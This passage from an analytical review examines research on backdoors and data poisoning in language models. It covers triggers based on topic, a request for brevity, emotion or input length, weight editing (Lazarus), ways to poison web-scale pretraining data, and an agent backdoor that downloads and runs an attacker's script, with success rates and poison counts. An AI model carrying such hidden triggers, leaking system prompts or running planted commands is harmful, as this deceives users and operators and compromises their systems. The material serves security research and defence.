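Extra examples about the topic had no effect unless the answers were slanted, and slanted answers had much less effect when the poisoned requests were about other things. Poisoning worked better than openly telling Alpaca to be negative, because Alpaca was poor at following that instruction. text-davinci-003 (last row) wrote the poisoned answers, which limited how much bias Alpaca could learn from them. Alpaca ended up about as negative as text-davinci-003 on all three topics, so it had learned nearly all of the bias in the poison. This is why a success rate of 44.5% can be a strong result, although other papers report rates of 90% to 100%. Some of the test questions also leave little room for bias, such as one asking which president Biden served under.

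Opinions about OpenAI were much easier to shift than opinions about abortion. Yan, Yadav and colleagues suggest this is because the pretraining data contains a long-running argument about abortion and comparatively little about OpenAI. If they are right, a new company or a little-known candidate would be an easier target than an old controversy, though they don't test this.

The slant lowered GPT-4's quality rating of the model's answers about Biden from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, but its rating of answers to general requests barely changed (5.1 to 5.0). A developer running only general tests would therefore miss the problem. Users asking about Biden would get worse answers, but the researchers read some of them and found the bias hard to identify without checking other sources.

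A second version of the attack made the model insert a harmless marker line into Python code. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to 164 programming problems, and in 3.0% of answers to similar questions about Java. This rule was harder to teach, taking about 260 examples (0.5%) to have any effect, and it worked less well on a 13-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion one. The researchers think a line unrelated to the request looks like noise in the training data, which larger models may be better at ignoring. The number of examples an attacker needs depends a lot on what they want to teach, so 52 is not a general figure.

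The attack also worked on a closed model. After the researchers poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for the clean model. Asking the model in the prompt to avoid bias cut the negative share to 12%, but had almost no effect on Alpaca's slanted answers.

In a footnote, Yan, Yadav and colleagues concede that "targeted poisoning attack" would be a more precise name than "backdoor attack", because the trigger is part of the request's meaning and nobody adds it. This matters little to the user, since the model follows a hidden, conditional rule either way.

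### Requests for a short answer

People often ask a model to answer in a particular form, such as in French or in under fifty words. In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (2025), He, Jiang and colleagues use these requests, which they call generation conditions, as triggers. Their attack, BrieFool, trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests in general but to comply when the request also asks for a short answer. Because people ask for short answers in many ways, the researchers collected a wide range of phrasings and used an algorithm to pick a varied subset for the poisoned training data.

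The abstract gives a success rate of 94.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo, measured at a poisoning rate of 10%. The success rate was 15.4% at 0.5% poisoning, 57.5% at 1% and 85.3% at 3%. Llama-3-8B needed somewhat more poisoned data and Mistral-7B somewhat less. These poisoning rates are well above Alpaca's 0.1%, but the two attacks are much closer in the number of poisoned examples. The clean training set here had only 2,000 examples, so 10% is around 200 poisoned examples and 1% is around 20.

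At a poisoning rate of 5%, the poisoned models complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests that did not ask for a short answer. Requests for French, for the active voice, or for a limited number of sentences or paragraphs also worked as triggers. BrieFool did far better than two older attacks, neither of which got above 57.2%, but He and colleagues tested all of them with varied wordings, which put the older attacks at a disadvantage because they rely on fixed trigger phrases.

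The backdoor does harm only when a request for a short answer is also harmful. Many people ask for short answers, but someone who wants a short summary of a meeting would get one. The backdoor therefore mostly helps people who want the model to misbehave, as a jailbreak would.

He and colleagues' second attack is more worrying for ordinary users. It makes a model reason or write badly when the request contains the condition, and their charts show a sharp fall in performance on school mathematics. He and colleagues don't say whether the clean model in this comparison also received the condition. This would matter if the condition was a limit on length, because a model with less room to show its working may make more mistakes even without poisoning. The poisoning also affected normal use. GPT-3.5-turbo's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.6 to 70.6 at a poisoning rate of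 5% and to 67.2 at 10%.

### Emotional style

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, use the user's emotional tone as the trigger. They sort emotional styles into four types, from hostile outbursts to humble pleading, by whether they are positive or negative and how intense they are. A language model rewrites a small number of ordinary instructions in the chosen style without changing what they ask for. To make the poisoned examples, they pair the rewritten instructions with a fixed response or a wrong category.

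With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack, called Paraesthesia, succeeded at least 98.25% of the time on each of four models with about 7 billion parameters. For instruction following, 1% meant 364 examples. Later training on clean instructions reduced the success rate only to 94.1% on Llama 2 and 90.4% on Vicuna. Those instructions were presumably calm, so they didn't contradict the rule the models had learned about emotional instructions.

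The best evidence that the models had learned to react to emotion is that rewriting the triggered instructions again to remove the emotion cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for all four emotional types. Removing only the capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji left the ASR at 93.1%.

In the reverse test, Liu, Li and colleagues added those same surface features to neutral instructions. The false trigger rate was high, with the backdoor activating in 45.3% of cases on average and 65.6% on one model. Emoji alone accounted for 31.0%. The researchers write that surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor, but their results show that a cheerful message with enough emoji would often trigger it.

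A user who lost patience with the model could trigger this backdoor without knowing it existed. How often that would happen is unclear, because language models wrote both the training and the test instructions that express emotion, and the published examples are cruder than most real complaints. In the instruction-following test, the user would get the same canned sentence whatever they asked, which is easy to notice. A slanted answer, as in virtual prompt injection, would go unnoticed for longer.

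### Input length

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, use the length of the input as the trigger, rather than its wording. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes tokens in parallel, so it needs separate information about each token's position. From this information, the model can tell how long its input is. If the poisoned examples all exceed a certain length and all have the attacker's answer, the model can learn to give that answer to long inputs.

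The first tests used a news classifier with four categories. The trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths or a minimum length, and the ASR was between 96.9% and 100% across four open-weight models. A clean model chose the attacker's category about 25% of the time, as expected by chance.

Long articles may differ from short ones in content as well as length, so Wen, Russinovich and colleagues checked what the model was reacting to. They took short articles that didn't activate the backdoor and changed only the position numbers that the model received with the tokens. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, and neither did padding the input with tokens that the model ignores. Tripling the positions, which makes the tokens appear further apart, activated the backdoor every time. The trigger is therefore the apparent distance between tokens, and the text can be anything.

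Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* brought three figures from this paper to a wider audience: 90 poisoned examples, a 75% success rate for a fake email call, and about 40% success after retraining. Each figure comes from a different experiment.

The 90 examples gave an average attack success rate of 91.4% (±8.5 points) on the news classifier. The email figure comes from simulated conversations in which the backdoored model should call an email tool and put the conversation so far in the message. It did so correctly in 24 of 32 conversations of at least 700 tokens. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 87%. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the first 30 tokens of the message matched the conversation, and no working email tool received the call. Below 500 tokens, the model made the call in 1 of 100 conversations.

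The 40% figure comes from a third attack, in which the model reveals its system prompt, the operator's private instructions. When the input was a few tokens longer than the chosen length, the model did this every time, even for system prompts that were not in its training data. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify news, it was about as accurate as a clean model (91.55% against 91.68%), but it still revealed the system prompt about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. So there is no evidence that 90 examples can teach a model to email conversations to an attacker, or that this behaviour would survive retraining. Wen and colleagues call the email attack a proof of concept.

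It still matters to users because the victim does nothing unusual. Seven hundred tokens is roughly 500 words, which many conversations reach within a few exchanges. But testers would reach that length just as quickly, and an attacker who set it higher to avoid them would also miss more users.

A bigger problem for the attacker may be that real datasets contain long inputs with correct answers. These weaken the backdoor, and any backdoor with a common trigger has the same problem. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples, the ASR fell to 78% when the trigger was an exact length, but only to 95% when it was a minimum length. They didn't test more than 100, and a company training on its own chat logs might have thousands.

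### Correct labels and low-rank training

The attacks described so far pair the trigger with a wrong or slanted answer, which a careful reviewer could notice. ProAttack, by researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and elsewhere, leaves every label correct. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, the attacker gives a particular prompt wording to some training examples that belong to the target category, and a different wording to all the other examples. The model learns to associate the first wording with the category, and later assigns that category to any input with that wording.

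The attack success rate was close to 100% on several text classification benchmarks. In some tests with very little training data, six poisoned examples were enough, though this is little evidence that six would be enough in a large dataset. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, points out that people often use prompt templates shared by others. A user who copied the attacker's template would supply the trigger with every request.

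The researchers also propose a defence: fine-tuning the model through a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of changing all its weights. They argue that tying a trigger to a label requires changing all the parameters, which an adapter doesn't allow. The adapter substantially reduced the attack success rate and largely preserved clean accuracy. The attack success rate climbed again as they raised the rank, which sets how many numbers the adapter can adjust. Zhao says the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA is limited as a general defence.

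A backdoor can be trained without changing every parameter. Wen and colleagues trained their length backdoor through adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32, and the attack success rate was 100% each time, slightly higher than with full fine-tuning (96.9%). Liu, Li and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 for all their training, and their emotional backdoor worked almost perfectly.

The labels probably explain the difference. In ProAttack's data every answer is right, so a model can fit all the examples by learning the task properly. The trigger is an extra shortcut, and a model with little room to change may never learn it. When the poisoned examples have wrong answers, learning the task makes the model worse at predicting them, and it can fit them only by learning the trigger or memorising them one by one. An adapter has more than enough capacity for a rule as simple as "long input, this answer".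 This explanation still needs a direct test, and the ProAttack researchers acknowledge that their defence needs more study against attacks with wrong labels. Many organisations already use LoRA because it costs little, but on this evidence they shouldn't assume that it also protects them from backdoors.

### Poisoned preferences

An attacker who poisons preference data can teach a rule without writing the bad answer. In Rando and Tramèr's universal jailbreak backdoor, the attacker marks the harmful answer as the better one, but only when the prompt contains a secret word. The loss that trains the reward model shows why this works. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the annotator preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

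$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss gets smaller as the preferred answer's score rises above the other one's. The reward model can fit both the honest comparisons and the poisoned ones by treating the secret word as a switch that reverses its idea of a good answer.

The attacker makes up the word. A single poisoned comparison could pass for an annotator's careless mistake, but the comparisons are easier to spot together because they all contain the same odd word. The attack also required poisoning roughly 5% of the data, far more than the 0.1% that shifted Alpaca's answers about Biden.

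### Editing the weights directly

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, an attack that alters the weights of a finished model. It changes fewer than ten neurons, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. A neuron in a language model reacts to a pattern in the model's internal state by adding something to that state. Many neurons hardly ever react, and Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that they react to the attacker's trigger and push the model towards a particular token. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, one neuron can force one token, and several in a chain can produce a whole command. Because these neurons had almost no part in the model's ordinary work, changing them barely affects it.

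In one demonstration, the researchers changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model for working in a computer terminal, and had it repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a common error message that served as the trigger, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script. A date can also be the trigger. In either case, the user does nothing wrong, and an agent would run the command with its existing permissions.

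Lazarus involves some fitting, although press reports are right that it doesn't require retraining the model as a whole. An edited neuron has to recognise the trigger, and *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that a simple classifier trained on about 50 examples can tell triggered inputs from others using the model's internal state. The research paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), also describes refining the edited neurons with stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. The attacker needs about as much computing power as it takes to run the model.

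The attacker also needs write access to the model file, which is much harder to get than adding a few dozen examples to a public dataset. A stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide it, so a company's own models are at risk as well as those it downloads. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Technical skill may be less of an obstacle. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes the researchers as crediting Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, with discovering most of the threat by itself.

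Edits like these are easy to find if the defender has the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot, so subtracting one file from the other reveals the edit. If the defender doesn't have the original, Microsoft recommends asking an advanced AI agent to look for anomalous weights. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, reasonably objected that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this method, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show it would catch edits designed to evade it. Help Net Security also quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as accepting that no scan can prove a model safe.

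Comparison with the original detects only changes made after the developer released the model. If the developer trained on poisoned data, the original contains the backdoor too, and the two files will match.

### Do attackers need optimisation?

The researchers in these experiments picked a politician, a word limit, a mood or a length as the trigger, without searching for the most effective one. In most cases, a few hundred poisoned examples or fewer were enough. The gradient-based search in the previous section used 40, which is not clearly fewer than the 26 to 90 that worked here, although the tasks and models differ too much to rank the methods properly.

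Hand-picked triggers sometimes fail. When Liu, Li and colleagues tested a rare two-letter string on instruction following, using the same 364 examples as in their own attack, the ASR was 1% or less on all four models. The trigger "cf" failed similarly on Flan-T5. But a short phrase about the current year, also chosen by hand by earlier researchers, had an ASR of at least 98.6% in the same test. An attacker whose trigger fails can therefore try a better one by hand before using an algorithm to find one.

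The hand-picked triggers may work so well because the models could already distinguish them from other inputs. Wen and colleagues could read the length of an input from the early layers of a clean model. Liu, Li and colleagues found that emotional instructions formed separate clusters inside Llama 2 before any poisoning, and the 50-example classifier in Lazarus depends on the same kind of structure. Poisoning then only has to connect an existing feature to a new output. The model has no such feature for an arbitrary string, so a search may help most with that kind of trigger.

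These attacks still make some use of algorithms. BrieFool uses them to choose the phrasings and match them with responses, but He and colleagues don't report how well it works without these steps. Lazarus fits a classifier and adjusts its neurons. In both cases, though, the attacker is free to choose the trigger.

A defender who looks only for optimised strings can miss backdoors with other kinds of trigger. ONION, a filter that deletes outlier words, reduced BrieFool's ASR by 1.2 points and Paraesthesia's by at most 0.1 on Llama 2. Against the length trigger, ONION's most aggressive setting deleted about a tenth of each input and reduced the ASR from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor.

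## Poisoned pretraining data

An attacker who targets a model's fine-tuning data or weights needs access to material that the developer controls. Pretraining data is easier to reach because most of it comes from the public web. But the attacker still has to get enough poisoned text into the corpus (the text the model learns from), and its effect has to last through all later training.

### Getting text into the corpus

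Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether an outsider could do this and found two ways.

One way to poison pretraining data is to buy expired web domains. Curators often publish large collections of captioned images as lists of web addresses, for reasons of copyright, privacy and storage, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve different images to people who download the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. They bought six domains from each of ten datasets, answered every request with an error message and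 kept a log. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before someone copies it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when its page is copied stays in that snapshot. Articles were copied in a predictable order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when each page would be copied. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Most of the other language editions they studied were easier to poison than the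 English one.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten image datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes with any change to the file. The researchers also added a hash check to the downloader that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

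Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting Wikipedia's snapshots by copying the articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back until trusted editors have undone the bad edits. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Neither remedy helps with Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to undo changes.

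Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how easily an attacker could get into Common Crawl by posting comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three proportions:

$$P(\text{included})=0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

The researchers scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments with poisoned text in saved copies of the pages, and posted nothing on real sites. The poisoned text survived the page's conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed the filters that the developers of Dolma 3, an open corpus, use to remove junk and text in languages other than English. An attempt to plant a comment on one of the scanned pages therefore had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. The true chance may be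 lower, because some sites block bots in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, and other developers filter differently.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). But an attacker would have to try to poison every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. Whether a more realistic effort would succeed depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs.

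### How many documents are enough

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether poisoned pretraining data could still affect a model after its developers had turned it into a chatbot. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Their four attacks tried to make a model produce gibberish, state a false belief, comply with harmful requests or reveal its prompt. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this further training, and the gibberish attack needed only 0.001%.

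Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion tokens, or millions of web pages. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a simple attack doesn't require poisoning a fixed share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger and a long run of random tokens. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power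 efficiently, so the larger models' training data included far more clean text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the number of tokens.

The researchers tested the backdoor by giving the models ordinary text with and without the trigger and measuring the perplexity of the output, which is high for gibberish. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

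The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{6\times10^{9}}=0.007\%\qquad\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^{9}}\approx0.00016\%$$

The attack still worked when the poisoned share of the corpus fell by a factor of 43. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.007% of every corpus, the largest would have required about 10,800 poisoned documents instead of 250. A percentage therefore understates the risk to large models. Collecting more text doesn't dilute the poison enough to stop the attack, and crawling more pages gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

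The number of poisoned documents matters more than the amount of clean text between them, because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to undo the backdoor. This is true even though the backdoor's weight in the training objective, given in the first section, shrinks along with the poisoning rate.

A second experiment fits this explanation. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German when triggered. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many of these examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them to succeed. They suspect the model must take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

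They found much the same in fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on $n$ examples of which $\beta$ were poisoned to switch off its refusals, they fitted the formula

$$\text{ASR}\approx0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the data, so this one shouldn't be trusted outside that range. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, it rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. "Near-constant" means the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data when the rest of the set-up stays the same.

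At a 0.13% chance per comment, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Automated posting could plausibly manage that many. However, their poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study were well over a thousand tokens long and consisted mostly of poison. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with one short poisoned comment each would have the same effect.

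The developer's data processing may also remove gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two thirds of the false claims intact.

### What later training removes

The gibberish backdoor is close to harmless, because an attacker could use it to make a model useless on certain texts but not to steal anything or mislead anyone. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions or refuse requests. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they didn't put their main models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pretrained model into a product.

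They did run smaller tests of further training. When they continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had spread the poison through the data. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean examples afterwards cut the success rate to almost zero.

As a stand-in for safety training, they also trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100 such examples reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. The comparison is reasonable for a backdoor that switches off refusals, since safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It is less informative about a behaviour that the developer hasn't thought to train against. According to Souly and colleagues, the jailbreak was the attack that mostly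 failed to persist in the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Graf and colleagues tested poisoning without a backdoor. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts praising one company over a rival, with no trigger, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests before fine-tuning, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning shrank this gap from 19 points to 2.6 in the largest model, and from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest. Larger models therefore lost more of the effect, but the experiment did not test whether this is also true of backdoors.

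### A backdoor in a command-line agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They then trained the models to work as agents that answer requests with terminal commands, using clean data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining corpus. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, because the script could then be changed at any time without touching the model again.

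The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which people at that company would supply themselves whenever they asked the agent to work on their files.

A language model wrote the poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the corpus. They looked like changelogs, forum answers or manual pages on many technical topics, and each stated as fact that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request. The table gives the results in percent after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

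| Parameters | File path: at least one hit in 32 answers | File path: single answers | Rare string: at least one hit in 32 answers | Rare string: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The 92% in the paper's abstract is the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For someone making a single request, the chance is 50.9%, which is still alarming. The results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

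Training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the file path was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RLVR. The backdoor could not be detected from general benchmarks either, since after pretraining the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

The clean models never issued the command, but this baseline is weak because a clean model could not have learned the attacker's web address. A more informative baseline is the poisoned models' rate without the trigger, which was at most 0.06% of answers to shell tasks.

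However, the two triggers were tested on different kinds of request. The requests containing the company's file paths all asked for help setting up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers left out requests to download or install anything, because such requests might act as triggers on their own. The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come partly from the tasks. Hu and colleagues also don't report what the agents do with the same setup requests when the file path is missing. If the backdoor responds to setup requests in general, it threatens many more users than the target company's staff, but testers would also be more likely to find it.

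The researchers searched the text of the agents' answers for the command but did not run it, although the abstract describes the agents as executing it. For the file-path trigger, a second language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of these commands would have worked. The agents were also not very capable. On a standard test of terminal commands, the largest poisoned models gave an answer identical to the reference 11.5% of the time, about the same as the clean model.

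How the attacker wrote the poisoned documents greatly affected the success rate. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gives the attacker's command, the success rate in the largest model was only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. If so, filters that look for fake conversations would catch only the weaker version of the attack.

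It isn't clear why larger models kept more of this backdoor but lost more of the bias towards a company. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may disturb a general preference, but those conversations rarely include the kind of file path that triggers this backdoor. The two studies also measure success differently and overlap in model size only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, so explaining the difference would require testing both kinds of poison in the same models.

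### Why 250 documents weren't enough for the agent

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues follow the 92% figure with the claim that the success rate stays positive at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. These results come from different triggers. The researchers tested the lower rates in the 4-billion model with the rare string, using one training run for each rate:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | At least one hit in 32 answers | Single answers |
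|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest rate, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 14 of 1,000 requests (1.4%). It never did so without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But in other runs, the poisoned models produced the command on up to 1.0% of trigger-free requests by the same measure, so a single run at 1.4% is weak evidence.

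Even at the full 0.1%, the backdoor worked on only some requests. If every answer had the same 3.96% chance of containing the command, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for about 73% of requests. The actual figure was 20%, so a minority of requests activated the backdoor often and the rest rarely did. An attacker who plants the rare string therefore can't rely on the agent retrying the same task.

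The agents never produced the command at any of the three sizes with 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish. These documents were shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them is a fairer comparison. They total about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a model of 13 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, the success rate for the agent was 1.4% in one run and at most 0.1% in the others.

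These results are consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed for one behaviour hardly depends on how much clean text surrounds them. They left open whether more complex behaviour takes more poison, and for this agent it evidently does. The two studies also measure success at different times. Hu and colleagues describe the earlier backdoors as surviving SFT and DPO, which is true of the work by Zhang and colleagues, but Souly and colleagues measured their main result before any such training.

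It is still unknown whether the agent's backdoor also needs a fixed number of documents, though a much higher one. The main experiments used the same amount of clean text at every model size, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. In the additional runs, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens of text, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion. Clean text may dilute this kind of poison, but the difference might equally be chance, because success rates in three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at a 0.1% poisoning rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

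The answer greatly affects who could carry out the attack. At the inclusion rate estimated for web comments, getting 500,000 documents into the corpus would take nearly 400 million attempts, about 2,000 times as many as for the gibberish backdoor. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, a corpus of trillions of tokens would require many times more still. An attacker might manage this by running a large network of websites or contributing to a dataset that developers copy whole, but almost certainly not by posting comments from a single machine. However, success rose with model size throughout these experiments, and the models that companies deploy are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable, though they haven't been able to test this.

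### Poison that hides its trigger

The researchers who ran the gibberish and agent experiments didn't use an algorithm to search for the most effective poison. They used random gibberish, and had a language model write the documents for the agent from a list of topics and styles. *Winter Soldier* (2025), by Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, does use optimisation. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the attack uses gradients to craft poison that teaches a model how to respond to specific prompts without showing it those examples in training. Hu and colleagues add that the trigger need not appear in the corpus.

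As with the concealed examples that Wallace and colleagues designed for sentiment models, the trigger wouldn't appear in a search of the corpus, so failing to find it wouldn't show that the data is safe.

Text of this kind still has to survive the developer's processing. If its effect depends on the exact choice of tokens, rewriting the corpus with a language model might remove that effect. The rewriting test by Graf and colleagues gives some support to this, because rewriting removed only the less natural kinds of poison, but they tested only poison written without optimisation.

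## Poisoned prompts, retrieved documents and memories

An attacker who can't poison a model's training data or edit its weights may still be able to change its input, such as the worked examples in a prompt, the private instructions of a customised chatbot, a document in a database, or a note saved in an agent's memory. These attacks need few resources because the attacker doesn't train anything, and they work on closed models. What the attacker must control varies widely, and only some of the attacks need someone to supply a trigger.

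### A false step in worked examples

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model reasons in the same way about a new question. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) poisons some of these examples. The attack adds a trigger to the question, inserts an extra step at the end of the reasoning and changes the answer to match. In the arithmetic examples, the extra step multiplies the result by 2.1. When a new question contains the trigger, the model usually adds the same step.

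The attack depends on that extra step. An older attack, which changed the answers in the examples but not the reasoning, never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on the same six tasks (three sets of maths problems, two of commonsense questions and a letter puzzle). BadChain's average success rate was 76.6% on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable. This is plausible, since the attack relies on the model copying a line of reasoning, but four models from 2023 or earlier are weak evidence for a trend.

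These rates include answers where the model followed the false step but also made another mistake. On the hardest maths set, Llama 2 followed the step 82.4% of the time but reached the attacker's exact answer only 5.0% of the time, though the user gets a wrong answer either way. The poisoned examples can also reduce accuracy on questions without the trigger. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same maths set fell from 59.6% to 42.6%, although GPT-4 lost very little on any task.

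Xiang and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger, a hand-picked string of symbols and a rare phrase that they asked a language model to supply. They describe the second method as optimisation and call the model a "one-step optimizer". With standard prompting, the phrase did better than the symbols on all six tasks with GPT-4, but worse on all six with PaLM 2.

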